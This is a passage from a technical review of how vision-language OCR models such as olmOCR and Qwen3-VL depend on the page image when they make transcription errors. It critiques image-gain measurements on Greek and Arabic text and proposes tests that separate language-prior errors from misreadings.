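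The type of model does not explain the size of the losses either. In the May version, CER rose by 12 points for LightOnOCR, 28 for olmOCR and 38 for DeepSeek-OCR, all specialist models, and by 21 points for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Image gain on the Greek pages

The researchers could calculate image gain for only three of the VLMs: olmOCR-2-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-2B. LightOnOCR's software did not allow a valid comparison between runs with and without the image, and the analysis did not work with DeepSeek-OCR's architecture. Traditional recognisers have no text generator that could run without an image.

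A program first aligned each transcription with the correct text, character by character, and each token then took the label that applied to most of its characters. The analysis compares four labels:

- **Correct:** the token matches the text on the page.
- **Perceptual:** the base letter is right, but a diacritic, a capital or the special form of sigma at the end of a word is wrong. In Arabic, the label covers errors in diacritics and spelling variants.
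- **Cross-script:** Latin letters replace letters of the page's own script.
- **Lexical:** the script is right, but the word is different.

Karamolegkou and colleagues mainly compared the types of error with one another, because many correct tokens have low gains simply from being easy to predict from the preceding text. The table gives the median gain for each label and, in brackets, the factor by which the image multiplied the token's probability.

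| Model | Correct | Perceptual | Cross-script | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.68 (2.0×) | 1.40 (4.1×) | 5.67 (290×) | 0.17 (1.2×) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 (1.6×) | 1.30 (3.7×) | 5.14 (171×) | 1.97 (7.2×) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 (3.1×) | 1.88 (6.6×) | 4.10 (60×) | 2.04 (7.7×) |

In olmOCR, the image raised the probability of a typical lexical error by only a fifth, as one would expect if the error came from the language prior. The median gain was lower for lexical errors than for correct tokens.

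The two Qwen models had the opposite pattern. Removing the image cut the probability of a typical lexical error to about a seventh or an eighth, a larger effect than for perceptual errors. This drop would not occur if the decoder had stopped using the image. The prior may still have contributed a great deal, since the measurements show how much the image raised the probability of the wrong tokens only.

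These results also don't match those from the scrambled pages. Qwen3-VL-8B and olmOCR differ greatly in the gain of their lexical errors, but in the May version their losses on scrambled text were only seven points apart. A model can evidently have a large loss on unfamiliar spelling and still have high image gain.

Cross-script errors had by far the highest gains in Greek. A gain of 5.67 is possible only if the token had a probability below 0.35% without the image, so the Greek text before it had made Latin letters very unlikely. The May version concluded that the page triggers these errors. This is plausible for an error such as ΠάULO for Παῦλος, because many Greek capitals look the same as Latin ones. It is less obvious for another of the study's examples, "ϑρsche" for ὄρχου, because the letters "sche" look little like the end of the Greek word but are common in German.

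### Pooled medians and paired differences

Each median in the table is calculated over all the tokens with a given label, pooled across pages. If olmOCR made many of its lexical errors on a few unusual pages, those pages would dominate its lexical median but not its perceptual one. The two medians could then differ because the pages differed.

The revised version therefore adds a paired comparison of lexical and perceptual errors from the same Greek material, presumably page by page, as in the study's other Greek tests. A negative difference means that the lexical errors had lower gains than the perceptual ones.

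| Model | Difference between pooled medians | Paired difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | −1.23 | −0.31 | .031 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.67 | +0.68 | below .001 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.16 | +0.10 | .19 |

The two methods agree closely for the Qwen models. For olmOCR, the paired difference is a quarter of the pooled one. The image boosted olmOCR's perceptual errors 3.4 times as much as its lexical errors by the pooled medians, but about 1.4 times as much by the paired difference. The figure of 0.17 thus seems to depend a lot on where the errors occurred, and the typical contrast within olmOCR's output is modest.

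The olmOCR difference is also uncertain. Its p-value of .031 means that if the two kinds of error had equal gains, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is below the usual threshold of 5%, but the researchers tested three models, which makes it more likely that at least one result would fall below the threshold by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of the three p-values by three and the next smallest by two. It would raise olmOCR's .031 to .062, which is above the threshold, while Qwen3-VL-8B's result would stay well below it. Karamolegkou and colleagues applied the Holm correction to their tests on scrambled text. If the .031 is also already corrected, this objection no longer applies.

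The result for Qwen3-VL-2B is compatible with no difference. The claim that general-purpose models differ from specialists therefore rests on one model of each type: Qwen3-VL-8B, which shows a clear positive difference, and olmOCR, which shows a doubtful negative one. A direct test would compare these two differences with each other. The data should allow this, since all three models transcribed the same pages.

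### One specialist model

Even a firm difference between olmOCR and Qwen3-VL-8B would not show that specialisation caused it, because the two differ in both base model and training. olmOCR's developers built it from Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier member of the Qwen family, and the May version argued that this helps isolate the effect of OCR training. Comparing olmOCR with Qwen2.5-VL would hold the architecture nearly fixed, but the study did not measure image gain in Qwen2.5-VL.

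Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) describe the training in *olmOCR 2*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 267,962 pages from more than 100,000 PDF files, using text that GPT-4.1 had produced from the pages. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on 2,186 synthetic pages. The rewards came from 30,381 automatic checks, such as whether a certain phrase or table cell appeared in the output. Finally, they averaged the weights of six models trained this way.

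Either stage could have strengthened olmOCR's bias toward expected words. If GPT-4.1 silently corrected misprints in the training pages, olmOCR would have learned to do the same. If the synthetic pages contained only ordinary text, the checks on them would have rewarded expected words. Both possibilities fit the English results from FaithC4, where olmOCR had the highest share of errors that restored the original word. Neither explains why the effect would appear in Ancient Greek, since Poznanski and colleagues modelled their checks on an English-language benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL may already have had low gains on Greek errors before the OCR training.

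The prompts differed too. The Qwen models received an instruction to transcribe the page exactly, keeping every accent, and their prompt mentioned Ancient Greek and Latin scholarly texts. olmOCR received the standard prompt from its own software. Each model had the same prompt with and without the image, so the prompt's effect partly cancels out. The prompt could still affect how much a model relies on the page, as the warning about typos did for Qwen3-VL-4B in FaithC4.

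Measuring the gain of LightOnOCR and DeepSeek-OCR would have helped most. Without them, "specialist" in the May version's conclusion means olmOCR.

### What changed with Arabic

An independent test in Arabic, with the same three models and many more samples, did not reproduce the split between olmOCR and the Qwen models found in Greek. If OCR training generally caused fluent errors to be independent of the image, it should have done so in Arabic too. The revised version therefore limits the claim to Greek, whereas the May version presented it as a difference between kinds of model.

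Cross-script errors changed even more, with the highest gains of any label in Greek but low gains in Arabic. The May version called script mixing "visually triggered in all models", but this now holds only for the Greek pages.

The shapes of the letters probably explain this difference. Greek and Latin share many capitals, so a printed Greek letter can be good visual evidence for a Latin one. Arabic letters look nothing like Latin letters. When a model writes Latin letters on an Arabic page, it has probably switched to another language or to formatting code, and the text it has already written then makes more Latin letters likely. Such tokens would have low gain because the model can produce them without support from the page. If this is right, we can't infer an error's cause from its category, even within one study that uses one set of rules.

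The failure to reproduce the split is harder to interpret, because the two datasets differ in more than language. Errors were measured by the page in Greek and by the line in Arabic. If the models received each Arabic line separately, they had much less earlier text from which to predict the next word, and each word took up more of the image. Both differences would weaken the prior's influence, so a tendency olmOCR has on full pages might not show up on single lines. The models have probably also seen much more Arabic than Ancient Greek.

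Given these differences, the Greek result could still be real but depend on long pages or on the language. The broader claim about specialists would still need evidence from other specialised models or from another language. Some of the remedies that the study tried also improved the Qwen models in one language and made them worse in the other.

### What "perceptual" and "lexical" cover

The labels "lexical" and "perceptual" do not cleanly separate whole-word replacements from misreadings of the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues use one set of rules to count errors by word and another to sort tokens for the image-gain analysis, and the two sets treat some errors differently.

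| On the page | In the transcription | Label in the count of words | Label in the image-gain analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| αὑτοῖς | αὐτοῖς | Accent or diacritic | Perceptual |
| καὶ | χαὶ | Character confusion | Apparently lexical |
| Παῦλος | ΠάULO | Cross-script | Cross-script |
| Any word | A word more than two edits away | Word substitution | Lexical |

The label in the second row is a problem. The word καὶ ("and") is one of the most common in Greek, and χαὶ is not a word. They differ by one letter, kappa against chi, and those letters look alike in many typefaces. This would ordinarily be called a visual misreading, and the study's discussion of the word counts describes character confusions as perceptual. But the image-gain analysis uses "perceptual" only for tokens with the right base letter. Because the wrong letter belongs to the same script, the only label left is "lexical", even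 though the description of that label refers to a different word.

One-letter misreadings that produce a real word fit the definition of "lexical". For instance, ἡμεῖς ("we") and ὑμεῖς ("you") differ only in their first letter, and either can fit the same sentence. Under the word-count rules, swapping them is a character confusion because it takes only one edit. Gardella and colleagues would also treat a misread letter on a damaged page as an ordinary recognition error. In the image-gain analysis, however, the same swap counts as a whole-word substitution.

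The difficulty is greater in Arabic. The words بيت ("house") and بنت ("girl") differ only in the dots on the middle letter. Mistaking one for the other is a misreading of tiny marks, much like misreading a Greek breathing, but it would probably count as a lexical error because the dots are part of the letter rather than an optional diacritic. The lexical category may therefore include a larger share of visual confusions in Arabic than in Greek, and this alone could change the comparison between the two languages.

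The labels matter because one-letter misreadings could easily outnumber true whole-word substitutions, which were not the main kind of error for any system. The high lexical gain of the Qwen models would then mainly show, unsurprisingly, that a misread letter depends on the letter's shape. It would be little evidence about whole-word substitutions such as "Uruguay" for "Paraguay".

The mixture of error types could also create a difference between models. Suppose that misread letters have high gains and whole-word substitutions have low gains in every model. If most of olmOCR's lexical errors were whole-word substitutions and most of Qwen3-VL-8B's were misread letters, their medians would differ in the way the study found, even if each kind of error had the same gains in both models. Pairing the errors by page would not remove this effect, because the two models' mixtures would differ on each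 page as well.

Sorting the lexical tokens by how many letters changed in the whole word would show whether this happened. Until then, the Greek figures are good evidence that many same-script errors in the Qwen models depend on the image, but weak evidence about whether whole-word substitutions do.

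## What image gain can and cannot show

Sorting the Greek errors more finely would make the averages easier to interpret, but image gain still would not show what caused an error, because different events can give a wrong word the same gain.

### High gain without reading the word

A gain of 3 on a wrong word means the image made that word about 20 times as likely. This increase could have come from the page's script, language, subject or layout rather than from the letters at that spot.

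The script alone can produce a large image gain. Suppose a model is about to write the first word of a page and, without the image, gives all Greek words together a probability of 2%. With the image, it becomes almost certain that the text is Greek. If nothing else changes, every Greek word, including those that appear nowhere on the page, becomes about 50 times as likely, a gain of 3.9. The effect fades once the transcription contains some Greek.

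The image also shows the text after the word, and the run without the image lacks that text. If the next line mentions Montevideo, "Uruguay" becomes more likely in the current line, even if the model cannot read any of the country's name. This raises the word's image gain, although the expectation is based on language.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) showed that an answer can keep its visual support after the object it reports is removed from the photograph. They took yes/no questions from POPE about objects that were present, such as a baseball glove, then blacked out the object along its exact outline, blacked out the whole rectangle containing it, or used an image generator to replace it with an unrelated object. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

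| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Answers are hard to judge when the object has been blacked out. A black shape with the outline of a glove is still evidence of a glove, and "yes" is a fair guess when a rectangle covers a player's hand. Replacing the object is a cleaner test because the correct answer becomes "no" unless a second glove remains in the picture. Even after replacement, the models answered "yes" to 27% to 63% of the questions.

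Lan and colleagues also measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no", which fell under all three edits but stayed well above their level with no image. "Yes" would therefore usually have a positive image gain even when the object is missing, because the rest of the scene supports it.

In Vankadaru and DuTell's images, by contrast, the object mattered more than everything around it. The choice of images probably explains the difference. The scene gives no help in identifying an eagle on a pirate's shoulder, but it helps a lot with a glove at a baseball game. Most words on a page fit their surroundings, as the glove does.

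### Low gain is normal

A low gain shows that the token was about as predictable without the image as with it, which is also true of many correct tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, calculated the same quantity for photo descriptions generated by LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most tokens had values near zero, and a small fraction accounted for much of the image's total influence. In their calibration data, the top 5% of tokens had absolute values of at least 2.3 for LLaVA and 3.0 for Qwen, so the image raised or lowered their probabilities at least 10-fold for LLaVA and 20-fold for Qwen.

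The paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image, which averaged 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Because the divergence can't be negative, a spread that wide means most values are tiny and a few are large. However, the paper gives 0.435 as the cut-off for the 5% of LLaVA's tokens with the smallest gains, which would put 95% of the tokens above it and contradict the peak near zero. The cut-off is probably misdescribed, since the paper's plots and the divergence figures both support sparsity.

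Part of the reason for low gains is arithmetic. A probability can't exceed 1, so

gain(t) ≤ −log p(t | prompt, earlier tokens)

If the text alone gives a word a probability of 0.8, the word's image gain can be at most 0.22, however clearly the model reads it. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model's use of the image from a low gain on such a word.

Shen and colleagues found the same overlap between right and wrong words. They compared token probabilities for clear and heavily noised photographs, using a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and 500 images. Their measure is

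d = (p_clear − p_noised) / max(p_clear, p_noised)

They call a token image-invariant if d lies between −0.25 and 0.25, which corresponds to a gain of about −0.29 to 0.29 relative to the noised image. These tokens included most of the hallucinated objects, but also most of the objects actually in the image.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language causes most of the hallucinations near image-invariant tokens, partly because about 95% of hallucinations occurred within three tokens of one. Chance could produce a similar figure. If only a third of all tokens were invariant and they were scattered at random, about 94% of positions would have one within three tokens, counting the position itself. The paper describes most tokens as little affected by the image, so almost any word, hallucinated or not, would be that close to an invariant token.

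### Text that already contains the image

The run without the image still includes everything the model has transcribed so far, and the model wrote that text while it had the image. Visual information therefore leaks into the supposedly image-free run through the earlier text, or prefix. Adding up the gains shows what this does:

Σ gain(t) = log p(whole text | image, prompt) − log p(whole text | prompt)

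The sum of the words' gains is the image's effect on the whole text. Information that affects several words contributes mainly to the gain of the first word that reveals it, because that information is already in the prefix when the decoder reaches the later words.

Suppose a page names Paraguay three times, and a smudge on the first mention leads the model to write "Uruguay". The second and third mentions are clear, but the model repeats "Uruguay" because it has already written it. The first error may have a high gain, but the other two will probably have low gains, since the prefix makes "Uruguay" likely with or without the image. Those two errors would then seem to come from the language prior, although they began with a misreading of the image.

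Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, measured how the image's influence changes as a description gets longer. They used the Hellinger distance between the predictions with the image (P) and without it (Q):

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ]

The distance is 0 when the two predictions agree and 1 when they have no tokens in common. It fell steeply as the model wrote more, which Anand and colleagues attribute partly to visual information that has passed into the generated text. As the distance approaches 0, the run without the image predicts almost the same tokens as the ordinary run and no longer serves as a contrast to it.

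In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in a caption by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image had the most influence at the start of the caption and at the start of some later sentences. They interpret the decline in influence as language priors gradually overriding visual information. But the decline also fits leakage, since the earlier words of a caption can make a correct word just as predictable as a wrong one.

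To offset the falling distance, Anand and colleagues also removed from the image-free run the words that received the most attention. The distance then no longer shrank as the text grew. This shows that the earlier words mattered to the later predictions, but not that they carried visual information, because removing important words would disturb any prediction.

The decline also complicates comparisons between right and wrong words. In 16,000 human-annotated captions, Sun and colleagues found that inaccurate descriptions were more common towards the end. If the image's influence falls along a caption while errors become more frequent, the image will have less influence on wrong words on average, even if it influences right and wrong words at the same position equally. This may explain some of the difference Ye and colleagues found between hallucinated and truthful objects.

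This general decline should be smaller in transcriptions, because each line of a page contains new words that the earlier lines don't determine. Leakage should matter most for repeated names, set phrases and errors that the model carries forward.

### Words written in pieces

A similar effect occurs within single words. Shen and colleagues describe a caption containing "Nintendo Wii console", where the brand is hard to make out in the photograph. The first piece, "N", and the last word, "console", depended on the image, but the pieces between them hardly did, because they usually follow "N" in that phrase.

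A median over tokens can therefore make a word seem independent of the image even when its first piece depended on it. Suppose a model writes a wrong word in four pieces with gains of 4.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The median is only 0.15, but the sum is 4.3, so the image made the whole word about 74 times as likely. A misread accent confined to one token with a gain of 1.4 has a higher median, although the image made that token only four times as likely.

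This could lower the medians for lexical errors in Karamolegkou and colleagues' analysis, since a whole-word substitution may contribute several predictable pieces while a wrong accent often affects only one. It does not easily explain why olmOCR and Qwen3-VL-8B differed in Greek. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted the Greek-compatible tokens in several of the models' vocabularies and found nearly the same number for olmOCR as for Qwen3-VL-2B.

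Adding the gains of all of a word's pieces avoids the problem, but longer words then have more chances to accumulate gain, so a fair comparison needs words of similar length. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) scores whole claims, such as that an object is present or has a certain colour. It compares each claim's likelihood given the image with its likelihood given a version without the relevant visual information. A positive difference counts as evidence for keeping the claim, but a scene that suggests an object without containing it could also produce one.

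### What to compare the image with

Image gain also depends on what replaces the image in the second run.

| Second run | What it still contains | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The prompt and the earlier text | Everything the image adds |
| Blank image | An image with nothing in it | The effect of this image compared with an empty one |
| Noised image | Coarse shapes, depending on the noise | Mainly the effect of finer detail |
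| Another page of the same book | The script, typeface and usual layout | The effect of this page in particular |
| The same page with the word hidden | All the other words on the page | The effect of the word's own pixels |

Removing the image leaves the model with an instruction to transcribe a page that isn't there, even though this seems the most neutral choice. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes models that answer as if they had an image when they have none. Their probabilities may then reflect an imagined picture as well as the text. The paper also notes that when the image is present, such an answer can't be detected from the output alone and has to be inferred by comparing the answers with and without the image. Identical answers suggest that the model didn't need the image, but it may still have used it.

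A blank image has the opposite drawback, because it is evidence that nothing is there. In their study of colours and materials, Zhang and colleagues used a grey square of 128 × 128 pixels. A square this small also shortens the input for models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which use fewer visual tokens for smaller images.

Lan and colleagues' results show how much the method of removing or degrading the image can matter. They added "unknown" as a third option to the yes/no questions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when there was no image. They chose it 78% and 81% of the time when the image was mixed with 75% noise, and 9% and 5% of the time when black covered 75% of the image. These models evidently treated noise as a reason for doubt, but not the absence of an image. Three of the other five models almost never chose "unknown" in any condition.

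The amount of noise also matters. Shen and colleagues used a very high level, 900 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, and note that less noise generally moves d closer to zero. The same token could therefore fall on either side of their cut-off depending on the noise level.

Using another page from the same book would remove most of the effect of script and typeface. Its words would contradict the transcription so far, however, and the model might start to copy them. Hiding only the word is more informative for a substitution, because it splits the ordinary gain into two parts:

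gain(w) = [log p(w | page) − log p(w | page with the word hidden)] + [log p(w | page with the word hidden) − log p(w | no image)]

The first bracket measures how much the word's own pixels contribute, and the second measures how much the rest of the page contributes. Suppose "Uruguay" has a probability of 0.05 without the image, 0.40 with the printed name hidden and 0.50 with the full page. The usual measurement gives only the total gain of 2.30, of which 2.08 comes from the rest of the page and only 0.22 from the printed name.

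### One word or the whole prediction

Studies also differ in whether they measure the change in the probability of the written token, as image gain does, or in the whole probability distribution over tokens, as a divergence does.

A word's image gain can be zero even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is large. Suppose that, without the image, a model gives "Uruguay" a probability of 0.50, "Argentina" 0.49 and "Paraguay" 0.01. With the image, "Uruguay" stays at 0.50, while "Argentina" falls to 0.01 and "Paraguay" rises to 0.49. The gain of "Uruguay" is zero, but the divergence is 1.87, about 20 times the average that Zhang, Li and colleagues report. The image strongly influenced the prediction and almost corrected the error, but the gain of the written word doesn't show this.

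Even studies that use the same divergence have reached results that seem opposed. Ye and colleagues found that the image influenced hallucinated objects less than truthful ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted their model's internal values more strongly where the divergence was large, and hallucinated objects received more adjustment than correct ones. These results may not conflict, because the second study's method also limits the adjustment where the model is confident, and that study counted only the hallucinations that remained after the adjustment. The two studies also used different models and different ways of removing the image. Still, there is no general rule that hallucinated words depend less on the image.

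A token can lose a lot of probability when the evidence is removed and still be wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of methods for text models, gives the example of a passage that contains a wrong date. When the passage is removed, the wrong date may be the token that loses the most probability. The same can happen with a word that a model misreads from a page when the image is removed.

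Image gains from different scripts are not comparable, even with the same measure and baseline. Qwen3-VL-2B has 769 tokens for writing Greek and 4,197 for writing Arabic, so it probably splits Greek words into more tokens and spreads each word's gain across them. The starting points also differ, because the Arabic test uses single lines with little earlier text and the models are probably better at Arabic than at Ancient Greek.

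Comparisons within one script avoid most of these problems. In Arabic, Karamolegkou and colleagues found lower median gains for lexical errors than for perceptual ones in all three models. Differences between Arabic and Greek don't affect that ordering, but it does depend on how they defined the two categories.

### Detecting errors from the difference

If wrong words tend to depend on the image differently from right ones, a program might be able to find them. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, using captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had written for 2,000 images. For each token, they recorded LLaVA's hidden state (the vector from which it computes the next token) with and without the image. The network learned to classify tokens as accurate or inaccurate from one of these vectors or from the difference between them.

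| Input to the classifier | Precision on inaccurate tokens | Recall | F1 | Overall accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state without the image | 66.8% | 61.0% | 0.638 | 81% |
| Hidden state with the image | 68.9% | 63.5% | 0.661 | 82% |
| Difference between the two | 77.3% | 66.9% | 0.717 | 86% |

The difference worked best, so it contains useful information about errors. But labelling every token accurate would be right 73% of the time, and using the hidden state without the image raised this to 81%, so about two thirds of the improvement was available without the image. Sun and colleagues think the classifier learned where in a caption errors tend to occur. The hidden state without the image also contains the caption so far, so it may show which objects have already been mentioned.

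The classifier's success doesn't show that inaccurate tokens have low image gain. Its input was a vector of about 4,000 numbers, and it could use any pattern in them, including signs that the image had strongly affected the token. The labels are also coarse. Automatic object detectors decided which objects were absent, and every token in a sentence with an absent object counted as inaccurate unless it belonged to a phrase about an object that was present, so many of the tokens labeled inaccurate must be ordinary words such as "the".

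*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether detectors use the image. It keeps the original captions and labels but replaces each photograph with a blank image. A detector that relies on visual information should do much worse, and most did. Two detectors, PAS and SVAR, kept most of their performance on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which suggests they relied on token position instead. Both did get worse on some other models, so a test on one model doesn't show what a detector uses in another.

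Even a reliable difference between averages is weak evidence about a single word. In Greek, olmOCR's lexical errors had gains about 0.31 lower than its perceptual errors in the paired comparison. As an illustration, if both kinds of error had normally distributed gains with a standard deviation of 1.5, a randomly chosen lexical error would have a lower gain than a randomly chosen perceptual one only about 56% of the time. Finding out why a model replaced a particular name therefore requires testing that name.

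### Four tests on one word

Suppose a page reads "The minister returned from Paraguay on Monday", and a model writes "Uruguay". Four tests would reveal much more about the cause than the image gain of "Uruguay" alone. The numbers below are invented, and all odds are for "Uruguay" against "Paraguay".

The researcher feeds the model the transcription up to "from" and records the probability of each name, with and without the page. The score for each name needs to be summed over all its tokens. Vankadaru and DuTell found that comparing only the first tokens predicted the model's choice almost perfectly in eight of nine models, but less well in Fuyu, whose tokens can merge several words.

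If the model ignores the image, the odds should be the same in both runs, say 30 to 1. In prior override, the page moves the odds towards "Paraguay" but not far enough, perhaps from 30 to 1 down to 1.25 to 1. In an image-driven error, the page moves the odds away from "Paraguay", perhaps from 1 to 2 up to 4 to 1.

The researcher covers only the word "Paraguay" with a patch in the colour of the paper and scores both names again. If the model was ignoring the image, nothing changes. In a case of prior override, the odds of "Uruguay" rise because the patch removes the evidence for "Paraguay". In an image-driven error, the odds of "Uruguay" fall, and "Paraguay" may become the more likely name. Covering another word of the same length shows whether the patch itself has an effect.

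The patch should be a rectangle, so that it doesn't preserve the letters' outline, and should cover the pixels before the image enters the encoder. Deleting the word's visual tokens instead may leave information about the word in other tokens. When Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on POPE fell by only about three points. They note that the encoder may already have mixed information between image patches.

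This test also shows how much the rest of the page contributes. If the odds for "Uruguay" are 3 to 1 from the earlier text alone and 30 to 1 from the page with the name covered, something else on the page raises the odds, such as a later mention of Montevideo.

The researcher can replace only the word's image, printing "Finland" in the same place and typeface. A model that ignores the image still writes "Uruguay". In the other two cases it should write "Finland", because the new word looks nothing like "Uruguay" and is strong evidence against it. To separate those two cases, the researcher can move the original scan of "Paraguay" into a sentence that favours neither country. The model should now read the name correctly if the prior caused the error, but write "Uruguay" again if the printed shapes caused it.

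A researcher can test how legibility affects the error by blurring the word in steps and, if possible, using a sharper scan. If the model ignores the image, the odds of "Uruguay" don't change. If the error is a prior override, blur raises those odds and a sharper scan lowers them until the model writes "Paraguay". The effect on an image-driven error is harder to predict. Strong blur should return the odds to their level with the word hidden, but slight blur could first raise them by making the two names look more alike. A sharper scan will help if the print was unclear, but perhaps not if the encoder represents clear print badly.

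| Test | Image ignored | Prior outweighs the image | Image causes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score both words, without and then with the page | 30:1, then 30:1 | 30:1, then 1.25:1 | 1:2, then 4:1 |
| Hide the word | Stays at 30:1 | Rises to about 30:1 | Falls to about 1:2 |
| Print "Finland" instead | "Uruguay" | "Finland" | "Finland" |
| Move the scan to a neutral sentence | Whatever the new text suggests | "Paraguay" | "Uruguay" |
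| Blur the word strongly | Stays at 30:1 | Rises towards 30:1 | Falls towards 1:2 |

The odds with the word hidden are based on the assumption that the rest of the page favours neither name. Both of the last two columns are consistent with the view that models weigh image and language together, provided that the odds change smoothly as blur increases.

Vankadaru and DuTell came closest to running all four tests, using objects in photographs instead of words. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered the log-odds of the answer supported by the image by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered them by 0.60 to 1.08 in the four models tested. Restoring only the object in a fully blurred photograph made the models follow the image more often.

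They ran a simpler version on three commercial models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models kept the image's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when the photograph was cropped to the unexpected object, and in 30% to 51% with a random crop of the same size.

These results show that the models used the right part of the image, but the choice of cases limits what the results can show about errors. Vankadaru and DuTell kept a photograph for a given model only if the model preferred the expected answer without an image. Every error they studied was therefore already favoured by the language prior, which excluded errors where the image leads the model away from a correct expectation. A study of transcriptions would have to select wrong words without considering how likely they are from the text alone.

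## Whether the correct reading is present inside the model

The tests on "Uruguay" infer the cause of an error from the model's output. Researchers can also look for the correct word in the model's intermediate values. If those values clearly support "Paraguay" just before the model writes "Uruguay", the model read the name and the prior overrode it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visual-utilisation failure. If support for "Paraguay" never forms, perception failed, which the paper calls a visual-representation failure.

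Some errors fall between the two. The image may support the correct word, "Paraguay", but support "Uruguay" more. A search inside the model would then find "Paraguay", even though the error is image-driven.

### One highlighted word per page

In their test with single highlighted words, Lee and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B. For each of 500 English documents, they picked a random word and made four versions of the page, with the word unaltered, scrambled, rewritten in look-alike letters or replaced by random letters.

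| Answer | Unaltered | Scrambled | Look-alike letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 96.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| Within two edits of the printed string | 0.6% | 20.5% | 24.8% | 17.2% |
| Looser resemblance | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Original word restored | – | 4.9% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Unrelated word | 2.8% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The study took two measurements at ten of the language model's 36 layers. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The first measurement is the cosine similarity between the feed-forward outputs for the altered and unaltered word, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second is the attention on the altered word's image patches as the model begins its answer, divided by the attention on the unaltered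 word's patches.

| Layer | Similarity, scrambled | Similarity, random | Attention ratio, scrambled | Attention ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 2.14 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9994 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| 28 | 0.942 | 0.898 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.882 | 0.793 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| 35 (last) | 0.602 | 0.321 | 1.39 | 1.13 |

Look-alike letters gave values between these two for similarity at the last layer (0.469) and for attention at layer 4 (1.69).

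The model restored 7.6% of scrambled four-letter words, 8.3% of five-letter words, 10.0% of six-letter words and 3.2% of seven-letter words, but none of the 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff after seven letters. The decline is clear, but the cutoff's position depends on only two restored seven-letter words, and if the true rate for longer words were 2%, the model would still restore none of 138 about 6% of the time.

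They also sorted the scrambled words into four equal groups by similarity at the last layer. The two groups with the lowest similarity contained no restored words, the next contained one, and the group with the highest similarity contained 19. The paper gives the rate in this last group as 4.66%, but that is 19 divided by all the scrambled words. The paper's four rates add up to the overall rate of 4.9%, whereas the rates of four equal groups should average to it. The breakdown by length covers 409 words, so each group has about 102, and the rate in the last group is about 19%, roughly four times what the paper states.

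### What a nearly unchanged state means

Lee and colleagues infer from the extra attention that the model detects the alteration, and they describe restoration as "a failure to act on it". In their account, a state that has barely changed still resembles that of a known word, so the prior can lead the model to answer with that word.

The same numbers support a perceptual explanation. If "sdanartd" leaves the model in almost the same state as "standard", the model has distinguished the two strings poorly. It would then restore the words whose altered letters changed its state too little.

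The similarity measurement can't distinguish between these explanations because Lee and colleagues took it at the last position of the input, where the model computes its answer, and not at the word's image patches. By the last layer, the vector at this position largely determines the first token of the answer. A restored word is by definition the answer the model should give for the clean page, so the two vectors should be similar whatever caused the restoration.

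The near-perfect similarity in the early layers is also uninformative, because the last position holds the same piece of the prompt every time and little information about the word has reached it by then. Even random strings, which the model never confused with the original word, had a similarity above 0.999 at layer 12.

Word length also fits both explanations. A scrambled short word looks more like the original because fewer letters have moved, but short words also tend to be common, so the model has strong priors for them.

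The unrelated answers may have a different cause. Most were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" when the highlighted word was "Leonardo". Lee and colleagues suggest that the alteration disrupted the state too much for the prior to recover the original word. But the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so in many of these cases it probably failed to locate the highlighted word and read a different part of the page.

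### Attention as evidence

Attention weights don't show what information a position receives or whether later layers use it. A scrambled word could draw more attention because the model has detected its odd spelling, which would be evidence for prior override, or because its letters are hard to identify, which would be evidence for a perceptual failure.

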